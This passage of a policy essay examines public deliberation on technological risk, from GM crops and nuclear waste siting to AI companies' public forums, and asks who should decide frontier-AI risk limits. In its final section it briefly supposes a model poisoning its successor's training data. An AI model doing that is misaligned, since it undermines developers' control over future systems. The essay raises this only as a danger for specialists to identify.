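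Independence also depends on who chooses the evaluator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Industrial plants there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers took a sample of 473 plants and had some of them audited under a new system. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other auditors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less.

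The experiment is an imperfect guide to AI. It changed several things at once, so random assignment may not account for the whole effect. Inspectors could also measure a chimney again, whereas nobody can remeasure the chance of catastrophe. A lenient judgement would therefore be harder to expose in frontier AI, which makes the choice of evaluator more important. However, Anthropic gave METR more access after METR had criticised its February risk report, which a company that wanted only flattering evaluators would probably not have done.

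Some other choices of evaluator invite more doubt. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm that formed a business partnership with it in December 2025 to bring its models to corporate clients. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work may make models safer, but it does less to reassure people who suspect that evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine.

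Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could assign evaluators so that no developer picked its own. Without similar government supervision, however, the industry as a whole would still choose its own evaluators.

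Even if the evaluator were perfectly independent, the company would choose the threshold and decide what to do if a model came close to it. A legislature could set the threshold instead and have a regulator assign the evaluators, as in Gujarat. Many Americans doubt that their government would do this well, but they can vote it out.

Only one piece of good news strongly raised trust among Slovic's students: that outsiders had been given the power to close the plant. An evaluator whose role is to investigate and publish cannot stop the release of an AI model. The answers of 103 students about a hypothetical nuclear plant are weak evidence of what people want from AI developers, but they suggest that giving someone outside the company the authority to stop a release would do more for public trust than another independent report.

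## How public deliberation on risk works, and its record with earlier technologies

Governments rarely give citizens as much power over a technology as the local board in Slovic's study had over its nuclear plant. More often, they ask citizens to discuss a risk and give advice, which they have sometimes followed and sometimes largely set aside.

### Joining analysis to discussion

The most influential design for public deliberation on risk comes from *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council. Federal agencies had asked how to put finished risk assessments into terms that officials and the public could use. The committee replied that doing so would often not help, because the assessors might have studied the wrong question.

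One of its examples was dioxin. In 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency completed a $6 million, 2,000-page reassessment of the chemical's dangers, which dealt at length with how cancer risk depends on the dose. A town deciding whether to accept a waste incinerator would also need to know about other chemicals and illnesses, and might ask why a place that already had several toxic sites should take another. Similarly, the government spent heavily on studying possible leaks from a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but many Nevadans wanted to know why their state, which had no nuclear power plants, should have the waste at all.

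The committee proposed an "analytic-deliberative process". Affected people, officials and experts first discuss what has to be decided and which harms matter. The experts analyse those harms and report back. The group then questions the assumptions, adds what it knows about local conditions and may ask for more analysis, and the cycle repeats. This happens before an agency proposes anything, whereas people at an ordinary public hearing comment on a nearly finished plan.

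Chlorine kills microbes in drinking water but leaves by-products that may themselves be harmful. In 1992 and 1993, interested parties negotiated limits on these by-products at the invitation of the Environmental Protection Agency, with a technical committee to analyse the risks. The negotiators soon found that they knew too little about untreated water in different regions to say how much infection would result from using less chlorine. They agreed on a provisional limit and on a second rule that made large water suppliers collect the missing data, so that the limit could be revised a few years later.

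The committee reserved the full process for the small number of decisions in which people disagree about the science, fairness or basic goals. It thought a standard procedure would do for most routine permits, and it accepted that the public often trusts specialists with matters such as aircraft safety. The National Academies also admitted that there was little systematic knowledge of what works, and that broader discussion takes time and money and can help those who profit from delay.

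### Three reasons to ask

The committee gave three reasons for involving the public. First, governments should have the consent of the people they govern. Second, participation improves decisions, because people outside the agency know things the experts do not. AIDS activists, for example, helped persuade the US Food and Drug Administration that some assumptions behind its slow approval of new drugs did not suit an epidemic. Third, participation may win acceptance and reduce conflict.

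A government can reasonably want acceptance, but an organiser who wants nothing else has a motive to manipulate the process. Such an organiser already knows which decision the public is supposed to accept, and may be tempted to invite people late, when only details are open, or to choose participants who are likely to agree. If the aim is also to find mistakes or obtain consent, a panel that rejects the plan has still served its purpose. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who run participation in environmental policy and found that the dominant reasons they gave for it were winning acceptance and meeting legal requirements.

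### The main formats

Organisers can choose from many formats, of which four are especially common:

| Format | Who takes part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Anyone who responds | A proposal, often close to its final form | Comments, which the organiser summarises |
| Consensus conference | About 15 lay people, usually selected from volunteers | Preparatory weekends, then several days of questioning experts | A report written by the panel |
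| Citizens' assembly | Often 50 to 150 people chosen by lot | Talks, documents and discussion over several weekends | Recommendations, usually put to a vote |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample of a few hundred people | Briefing papers, small-group discussion and questions to experts | The same survey before and after, with no joint recommendation |

Mini-publics, such as citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, are groups of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population. The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, developed the consensus conference in the 1980s.

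A small panel can easily miss a minority view. If 5% of the population holds a view, a random panel of 15 has a 46% chance of including nobody who holds it (0.95¹⁵). For a panel of 150, the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

Random invitations also do not guarantee a random group, because most people decline. Suppose a quarter of the population strongly opposes a technology, and 3% of these opponents accept an invitation but only 1% of everyone else does. Opponents will make up half of those who accept (0.25 × 3% = 0.75 × 1%). Organisers usually select the final group from the volunteers to match the population on age, sex, education and region. That will not remove the surplus of opponents unless they also ask volunteers about their attitudes and balance the group on those.

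Once the group meets, the organisers have to keep the evidence balanced. A common method is to have advocates from opposing sides check the briefing papers and appear before the participants together. Trained facilitators try to stop confident speakers from dominating. To find out whether the discussion changed anyone's mind, researchers survey participants before and after, and ideally ask the same questions of a similar group that did not take part. The effect is then

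effect = (change among participants) − (change in the comparison group)

Without the comparison, a swing caused by the week's news could look like the result of deliberation.

### Britain's debate on modified crops

In 2002 the British government agreed to sponsor a public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It also commissioned a review of the science and a study of the economics, and trials on working farms had already begun. An independent board ran the debate, called GM Nation?, for six weeks in June and July 2003. The government promised to listen to what people said but did not promise to follow it.

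*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, by the official evaluators Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), reports that the organisers began with nine small workshops, eight of them with people not already involved in the issue, so that ordinary citizens could influence which questions the debate would cover. About 20,000 people then went to open meetings around the country, and more than 36,000 questionnaires were returned. On 54% of the forms, people said they never wanted GM crops grown in the UK, according to GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*.

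However, anyone could fill in a form, and opponents had more reason to. The evaluators therefore commissioned a representative survey of 1,363 people just after the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The 54% and 36% can't be compared directly because the questions were too different. But Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared answers to equivalent questions and found that the debate's respondents did not represent the public, much of which was ambivalent. A Conservative MP nevertheless told the House of Commons that the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed growing GM crops commercially.

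The organisers had foreseen the problem and recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population. They met in ten groups, spent two weeks researching the subject themselves, and met again. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told the UK Parliament (2004) that people not already engaged with the issue were more open-minded than the activists, but seemed to become more hostile as they learned more. This suggests that the opposition was not confined to campaigners, but the evidence is weak because the group was small and no similar group was questioned twice without attending the meetings.

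The debate's timing was a bigger problem than its sampling. The farm trials tested how the weedkillers used on GM crops affected wildlife, and the first results came out in October 2003, three months after the debate had closed. The UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004) reports that GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for many groups of wildlife than the conventional crops, while GM maize was better. The public had discussed the crops without the most important new evidence, and nobody brought the results back to the public afterwards, although the American committee's design would have required it.

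Beckett's decisions in March 2004 followed the results of the trials. She opposed growing the beet and the oilseed rape, and agreed in principle to the maize on certain conditions. When asked what the debate had been for, she said it was meant to explore people's concerns and had never been a kind of referendum. She had a fair case, because she was an elected minister who had taken scientific advice on each crop, and the people who completed the questionnaires had selected themselves. But Rowe and colleagues criticised the debate's lack of clear aims and judged its influence on policy to be minor, as participants had suspected it might be.

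Three weeks after Beckett's statement, Bayer, the only company with permission to grow the maize, abandoned it. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports that Bayer said government constraints had made the crop uneconomic. Opponents got the result they wanted, but the debate had done little to bring it about.

### A site for Canada's nuclear waste

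In 1998 a Canadian federal panel reported on a plan to bury used nuclear fuel deep in rock. After hearing 531 speakers, it concluded that the plan's safety had been adequately demonstrated for that early stage from a technical point of view, but not from a social one. It also concluded that no plan would be acceptable without broad public support.

Four years later, under a new law, the companies that produce the waste set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) to start again. It spent three years consulting more than 18,000 people before recommending anything. As part of this, 462 citizens from varied backgrounds attended day-long sessions to work out which values should guide the decision. NWMO then asked people to judge the technical options against those values. *Choosing a Way Forward* accepted that society has to decide whether a method is safe enough to go ahead. Like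 the earlier plan, NWMO recommended burial, but in stages, with continuous monitoring and the possibility of retrieving the fuel.

The search for a site began in 2010 and covered 22 communities. According to The Narwhal, the organisation said it would not choose a site without the consent of the nearest municipality and First Nation. In a poll in the township of Ignace, in north-western Ontario, 77.3% voted yes, according to the law firm BLG (2025). Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation also said it was willing to continue, and in November 2024 the organisation chose their area.

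This process succeeded in finding willing hosts for a hazard that most places refuse, probably in large part because communities could say no. It was also slow, taking 22 years from the founding of the organisation to the choice of a site. Ignace stood to receive about C$170 million for hosting the waste, so its vote reflected more than trust in the safety case. Towns along the transport routes had no vote.

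The First Nation agreed only to the next phase of the process, which was to include detailed assessments. World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026) reported in June 2026 that ministers had proposed the repository for the Building Canada Act's list of projects of national interest. Opponents argue in We the Nuclear Free North's *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository* (2026) that listing would guarantee approval whatever the evidence on safety. If they are right, the government would be settling in advance a question the communities had reason to think was still open. The public can comment until 15 January, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment* (2026).

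### France's climate convention

The French Citizens' Convention for the Climate had a bolder mandate than either. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax. From October 2019, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Lawyers helped them draft their proposals as legislation. Macron promised to submit the results "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into regulations.

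The members presented 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three within days, including a tax on large dividends, and the government and parliament weakened many others over the following year. For example, the convention had wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. In early 2021 the members met to grade the government's treatment of their proposals and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. The government maintained that it had adopted most of the proposals at least in part.

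The legislators were entitled to amend the proposals because French voters had elected them. The 150 members were accountable to no one, and being chosen by lottery gave them no authority over other citizens. Macron's mistake was to promise something that parliament could refuse. He could have promised to answer each proposal publicly, with reasons. Elected politicians would still have made the decision, and the members could have held him to his promise.

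### Can lay people handle technical risk?

Members of a citizens' panel need to be able to question experts, notice what is in dispute and reach a judgement that fits the evidence, but they are not expected to check a reactor's engineering.

President Moon Jae-in of South Korea had campaigned to scrap two partly built nuclear reactors, but in 2017 his government paused construction and held a deliberative poll on whether to finish them. In an initial survey, 36.6% wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to stop, and the rest were undecided. A sample of 471 citizens then studied material from both sides for about a month and spent three days together. At the end, 59.5% favoured completing the reactors and 40.5% favoured stopping. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, so they had treated the two reactors and long-term policy as separate questions. The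 government resumed construction despite Moon's pledge.

This does not prove that they were right about the reactors, since there is no agreed correct answer to check such a decision against. In 2002 the American researcher Thomas Beierle tried to assess the quality of such decisions by reviewing 239 published cases in which citizens or interest groups had helped to make environmental decisions. In most of the cases where quality could be judged, the decisions seemed better than what would probably have happened otherwise, and the more intensive processes did best. But people are more likely to write up a process that went well, and many of the participants represented organised groups with their own experts.

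Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when they hear that a health programme will save 200 of 600 lives than when they hear that 400 will die, although the outcome is the same. In an experiment with about 580 people, published in 2004, the political scientist James Druckman found that this effect shrank or disappeared when participants also heard the opposite wording, or talked with people who had heard it. A well-run panel also exposes its members to competing descriptions.

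Discussion can also make judgement worse. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people in Colorado, in small groups drawn either from liberal Boulder or from conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed several subjects, including whether the United States should join a treaty on global warming. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were more strongly in favour and the Colorado Springs groups more strongly against, and views within each group had become more alike. The groups had no briefing papers, no experts and hardly any internal disagreement. The result therefore supports mixed membership and balanced evidence more than it counts against panels, but it is also evidence that discussion alone is not enough.

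On this evidence, lay people can weigh technical risks sensibly if the process is good, but they still depend on experts for the facts. If all the experts a panel hears from share a blind spot, the panel will probably share it too. An organiser who picks the experts also has great influence over the result.

### What everyone else thinks

Even the largest of these mini-publics included only a tiny fraction of the population. Descriptive legitimacy depends most on how the people who did not take part react, especially those who dislike the result.

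In the British survey after GM Nation?, 81% agreed that the general public should be involved in decisions about GM food, and 45% wanted to be consulted personally. Only 19% were confident that the government regulated GM food adequately. However, respondents expressed their wish to be involved before any decision was made, and people may feel differently once a panel has decided against them.

To test whether a fair procedure makes people more willing to accept a decision, researchers describe a decision to them and vary both how it was made and what was decided. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues in Sweden reported a large series of such experiments in 2019, some in real settings. A fair procedure made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the decision mattered far more. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found a related pattern in surveys from 15 Western European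 countries, where support for citizens' assemblies depended partly on whether people expected an assembly to recommend what they wanted.

The procedure still matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who like a decision rate its legitimacy at 7 out of 10, people who dislike it rate it at 4, and involving citizens adds half a point to each rating. The outcome has six times the effect of the procedure, but involving citizens still raises the rating among people who dislike the decision to 4.5, and the government most needs their acceptance. Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien made this argument in 2022, saying that researchers should compare people who dislike a decision made with citizens' involvement with people who dislike one made by politicians alone. In their experiments, the first group judged the process to be fairer.

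The benefit also depends on whether the government adopts the panel's recommendations. In an online experiment, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere showed 3,102 Belgians different accounts of a political decision. People expressed more political support when the government consulted a mini-public and fully adopted its recommendations than when politicians decided without one. When the government consulted a mini-public but did not adopt its recommendations, support was lower than if it had never asked. The French government took that risk with its promise. A government that expects to reject a panel's advice may do better not to convene one.

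## Public deliberation on AI so far

Governments organised most of the earlier public deliberations on crops, climate and nuclear power, but the companies that build AI organised most of the first ones about it. The same company therefore often chose the question, paid for the discussion and decided what to do with the answers.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written statement of how they should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public input into technology, to see what would happen if ordinary people supplied the principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they tried this because language models tend to express the values of a limited part of society, and researchers had no well-defined way to bring the public's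 views into training.

The organisers recruited about 1,000 people who roughly matched the US population. They used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They did not question experts or discuss the statements with one another, so the exercise was closer to a survey than a citizens' assembly.

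Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike. To find statements that every group could accept, the researchers used a score that is roughly:

group-aware consensus = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

In an invented example, 800 people belong to one group and 200 to another. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one agree with a statement, 76% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.18. A statement that 65% of each group agrees with scores 0.42, despite having less support overall. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this objection, though it does not protect a minority too small to form its own group. The two groups in the real vote disagreed over whether the common good should come before individual rights. Neither that principle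 nor its opposite got into the public's constitution.

Huang, Siddarth and two Anthropic researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing answers, such as "choose the response that is most balanced". A model uses these instructions to choose between pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. The participants did not vote on the final wording.

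About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

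In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. One pair of models is limited evidence for that claim. A few principles may have reduced the bias, and Anthropic's staff could have written them without public input. *C3AI* (2025) also notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows specific principles in its constitution.

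The exercise had little practical effect. Anthropic trained only a research model on the public's constitution, although it later used one clause to train a model it released. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. By then, the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries questions including how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews reached about eighty times as many people as the 2023 exercise but gave them no role in drafting the rules.

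### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

OpenAI began in 2023 by paying ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants to its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, to build prototypes for collecting the public's views. It did not promise to adopt what any team produced.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for developing policy. Members of the public discuss a question online, and software looks for statements that people on different sides support. OpenAI's GPT-4 turns these into draft policy clauses, experts and the public revise them, and the public votes on the result. The team ran three trials with Americans, on how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Between 75% and 81% supported the final guidelines.

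Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. The company did continue on a modest scale. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey comparing the views of over 1,000 people worldwide with the Spec. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. This is the clearest case so far of a company changing its published rules after asking the public, though OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

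Meta has run more forums than any other AI company. It ran most of them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose director, James Fishkin, invented the deliberative poll. The first forum, in 2022, brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality.

Meta then held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes, with national samples totalling 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues found in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) that by the end, majorities accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers, and could seem human, as long as users knew.

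A later forum also included poorer countries. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of about 1,000. Another 550 people in the United States and India discussed privacy and user controls for devices such as smart glasses, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*.

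Meta uses the results of its forums to inform its policies and products, but it has not committed to following them. It is hard to trace a product decision to a forum, because a company can say a result "informed" a decision without saying what it would otherwise have done.

### Hiring algorithms and AI agents

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which concern work, healthcare, housing, consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use AI. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part. The act covers predictive systems that help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and not generative AI, so the discussion was not about frontier models.

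The lab compared the results with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. Groups of this size can reveal only a fairly large effect of deliberation. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, the margin of error for the difference between participants and a control group is about

1.96 × √(0.25/*n*₁ + 0.25/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. That comes to 9 percentage points for the national groups and 18 for the Colorado ones. If deliberation moved one Coloradan in ten from no to yes, a comparison of the final answers could not distinguish the shift from chance. Tracking the same people's answers before and after can narrow the margin somewhat. The lab had no authority over legislation, so the participants could only offer lawmakers advice.

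A month later the lab ran a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as participating companies. It does not list Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which make the strongest public models. The 503 participants came from representative samples of the United States and India. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing papers for balance.

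Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. In deliberation they were open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them. The lab's announcement gives no before-and-after figures, so readers cannot tell from it how much the discussion changed participants' views. It also includes no commitment from the companies to change anything. The lab planned a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

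### Engaged California

California's government has asked its residents about AI through Engaged California, a programme it first used in 2025 to consult people affected by the Los Angeles wildfires. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Governor of California, 2026) described two stages. From May, anyone in the state could answer questions online about AI and work and suggest what the government should do. The state would then select a smaller group, reflecting the workforce, for live discussions.

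The state drew that group from people who had already volunteered online, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. The group may therefore have included too many people with strong views on AI. Over 2,700 Californians took part in all, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*.

The state published its report on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most supported themes: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. One participant wanted companies to "open up their black box". The state had asked about work, but people evidently also wanted to talk about safety and power over companies.

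The recommendations will "help guide" policy, a promise that does not commit the state to any specific action. The Governor of California (2026) had also promised in May that the results would help inform all the state's work under a new executive order on AI and jobs. It is too early to say what either promise will lead to.

A law passed in September makes the programme a permanent part of state government from January 2027. According to CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026), outside organisations can help pay for a deliberation but cannot choose its topic or take part in it, and the state must report each year whether it has implemented earlier recommendations and whether they helped. Participants do not choose the topics. As the bill stood in April, two legislative leaders and a member of the governor's cabinet would choose them, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026). The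 duty to report still goes further than anything the companies have accepted, because it will let Californians see when the government has ignored them.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Campaigners want similar public deliberation in international talks on AI. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* describes a campaign to build local assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation into talks such as the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026. The campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and groups from several continents.

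The campaign launched a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting and published recommendations for the next dialogue at the end of July. In September it organised workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. Citizens have not yet decided anything through the campaign, and governments would have no obligation to respond to any assembly.

### How much power the participants had

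*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for how much power an authority, such as a company or regulator, has handed to a democratic process. The scale is based on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The table's classifications of Anthropic's 2023 exercise, Meta's forums and Meta's Oversight Board come from the paper, and the other entries follow from its definitions.

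| Level | What the democratic process does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone | Anthropic's January 2026 constitution |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which chooses the question and interprets the answer | Anthropic's 2023 exercise, OpenAI's 2025 survey, Meta's forums, the forum on AI agents, Engaged California |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority rejects it under rules fixed in advance | None of the AI exercises |
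| L3 | Makes a binding decision | None of the AI exercises |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a stated condition is met | The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts |
| L5 | Also controls when and how such processes take place | None of the AI exercises |

Meta set up the Oversight Board to hear disputes about what people may post. The Board's members are not a representative sample of the public, and its wider policy advice is only L1. But Meta is bound by the Board's rulings on individual posts, which shows that a technology company can bind itself to decisions made outside it. Canada's promise to find a willing host for its nuclear waste came close to L3, since a community could refuse. President Macron promised the French climate convention at least L2 but delivered L1.

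A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can carry out the decision, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. Without these conditions, an authority may bind itself to a poor decision.

None of these exercises set a tolerance for catastrophic risk, and none could stop the release of a model. The organisers asked about chatbots, wearable devices, agents, predictive algorithms and work. In Anthropic's exercise people could write any statement they liked, including one about catastrophe, but a principle in a constitution guides a model's behaviour and does not limit how dangerous a model the company may release.

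Yet Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing a decision is strongest when the decision burdens other people, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of sharing it. A release that risks catastrophe meets all three conditions, and they name the safety thresholds for releasing more capable models as a plausible candidate for shared decision-making. The companies have instead consulted people mostly about products, which users can often refuse to buy.

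California handled catastrophic risk separately. On 18 November, five weeks after the Engaged California report, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set mandatory safety standards and have the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors and, in an emergency, to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names four experts who advised on the proposals, three of them professors, and says the agency consulted the state's emergency office.

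The office that runs Engaged California is part of the same agency, which could easily have asked participants when a shutdown would be justified. But the arrangement is defensible because emergency powers are a technical subject, the governor asked for the advice, and voters can hold the governor responsible for it. If the proposals become law, they will restrain developers far more than any of the public exercises has.

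### Pilots or token gestures

Some critics suspect that companies hold forums to look accountable while keeping every decision for themselves. Landemore doesn't accuse the companies of bad faith, but her criticisms support much of the critics' case. She notes that Anthropic showed in 2023 that its method worked, then wrote its next constitution without using it. She also urges Meta to build a permanent institution instead of "one-off pilots measuring sentiment".

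A company can also treat a forum as an endorsement. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the views expressed in the forum on agents underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. That may well be true, but a company that only ever hears that it was right has given the public no power. Outsiders learn more from cases where the public and the company disagree. OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec are the best evidence in the companies' favor.

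Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies, organisers and the public all need practice at deliberation, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. They would rather compare a company with its rivals and its own past than with a perfect democracy. They also want to use their scale to expose companies that claim to be more democratic than they are. Alice Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, defends the forums she helps to run at Stanford by arguing that companies working in isolation miss things users would notice. She concedes that voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and wants policymakers to encourage deliberation.

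Most of the people judging these exercises have a stake in them, though that does not make their arguments wrong. Siu's lab organises forums for Meta, two of Ovadya's co-authors work at Meta, and several others belong to organisations that design or promote such processes. Landemore is a prominent advocate of citizens' assemblies.

The case for starting small is convincing for decisions about release, because a thousand people voting on short statements, without hearing from experts, should not have the final word on whether a model is too dangerous. It is much less convincing as a reason to stay at L1 for other decisions. Ovadya and colleagues point out that Anthropic's exercise could have reached L2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them. This would have required no new technology, and Anthropic would have kept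 a veto.

Pilots should also lead to processes with more power. Since 2022, Meta's forums have covered virtual reality, then chatbots, then wearables, without gaining any. OpenAI has made modest progress, from grants to a survey that changed some of its rules. Anthropic went from L1 back to L0 on its constitution. On this record, the critics are right that the companies have kept control.

The other half of the charge, that forums give companies legitimacy they have not earned, has less support. Fishkin said that the forum on agents was building trust, but the lab's announcement includes no measurement of trust. In September 2026, after several years of such exercises, 74% of Americans still had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most had probably never heard of the forums. There is little sign that the forums won over the general public, although they may have impressed regulators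 or journalists.

Ovadya and colleagues argue that government regulation of AI is crucial but insufficient, because companies know their systems better, can decide faster, and create risks that cross borders. Companies' knowledge and speed matter little while they ask the public only minor questions. The point about borders is stronger, since Meta's forums included Nigerians and Turks, who have no vote in California or Washington. However, Meta asked them about chatbots, and the forums gave them no more say over the release of a frontier model.

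## What public participation would change in the governance of frontier AI

The companies' public forums left every decision about dangerous models with the companies. A government that wanted to share those decisions with the public would first have to work out which ones the public can make, because 150 people chosen by lot can judge how much risk is worth running but can't audit how a developer trained its model.

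### Who should decide what

Specialists are better than other citizens at finding unfamiliar dangers, such as the possibility that a model might poison its successor's training data. But specialists also leave harms out, and the people who would suffer from those harms are the most likely to notice. A regulator could draw up a list of possible harms, let citizens add to it, and publicly explain any removals. Under international standards, organisations are already supposed to identify the people their AI systems may affect, but Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for involving those people are limited or underused.

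How much risk to tolerate is mostly a question of values. The blogger Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, considers citizens' assemblies exceptionally well suited to it, partly because it doesn't need an immediate answer. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, a group that promotes such assemblies, similarly argues in a speech summarised in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* that experts can tell us what is possible, but we need public deliberation to learn what is desirable. A legislature should still make the final decision on the risk limit, since voters cannot remove the members of a citizens' assembly.

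Specialists who don't work for the developer should judge whether a particular model stays within the limit. In an emergency, officials may have only hours to act. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so citizens could have influenced the response only by agreeing beforehand on what officials may do.

The pace of development is the hardest decision to assign. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A government can't learn from those answers how much to slow it. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, likewise sees polls as only a broad indicator of how people would judge specific proposals. A mini-public could weigh the harm of delaying cures against the benefit of safer models,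 but one country can set the pace only for companies it has power over.

| Decision | Who decides | What others contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms to assess | Regulator | Citizens add harms, and specialists look for unfamiliar ones |
| How much risk to tolerate | Legislature | A mini-public recommends a limit after hearing experts |
| Whether a model meets the limit | Regulator | An independent evaluator tests the model, and a review panel hears disputes |
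| What to do in an emergency | Named officials | A mini-public helps set the bounds in advance and reviews the response afterwards |
| How fast to develop | Legislatures, and governments by agreement | Citizens say what a delay is worth to them |

The weak point of this division is that measuring also involves values, so citizens could set a limit and still lose control of what it means in practice. One remedy is to ask citizens for two figures, the limit and how sure the regulator must be that a model is below it. Evaluators could also send the few borderline cases that change the verdict to a review panel.

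### One release, from limit to verdict

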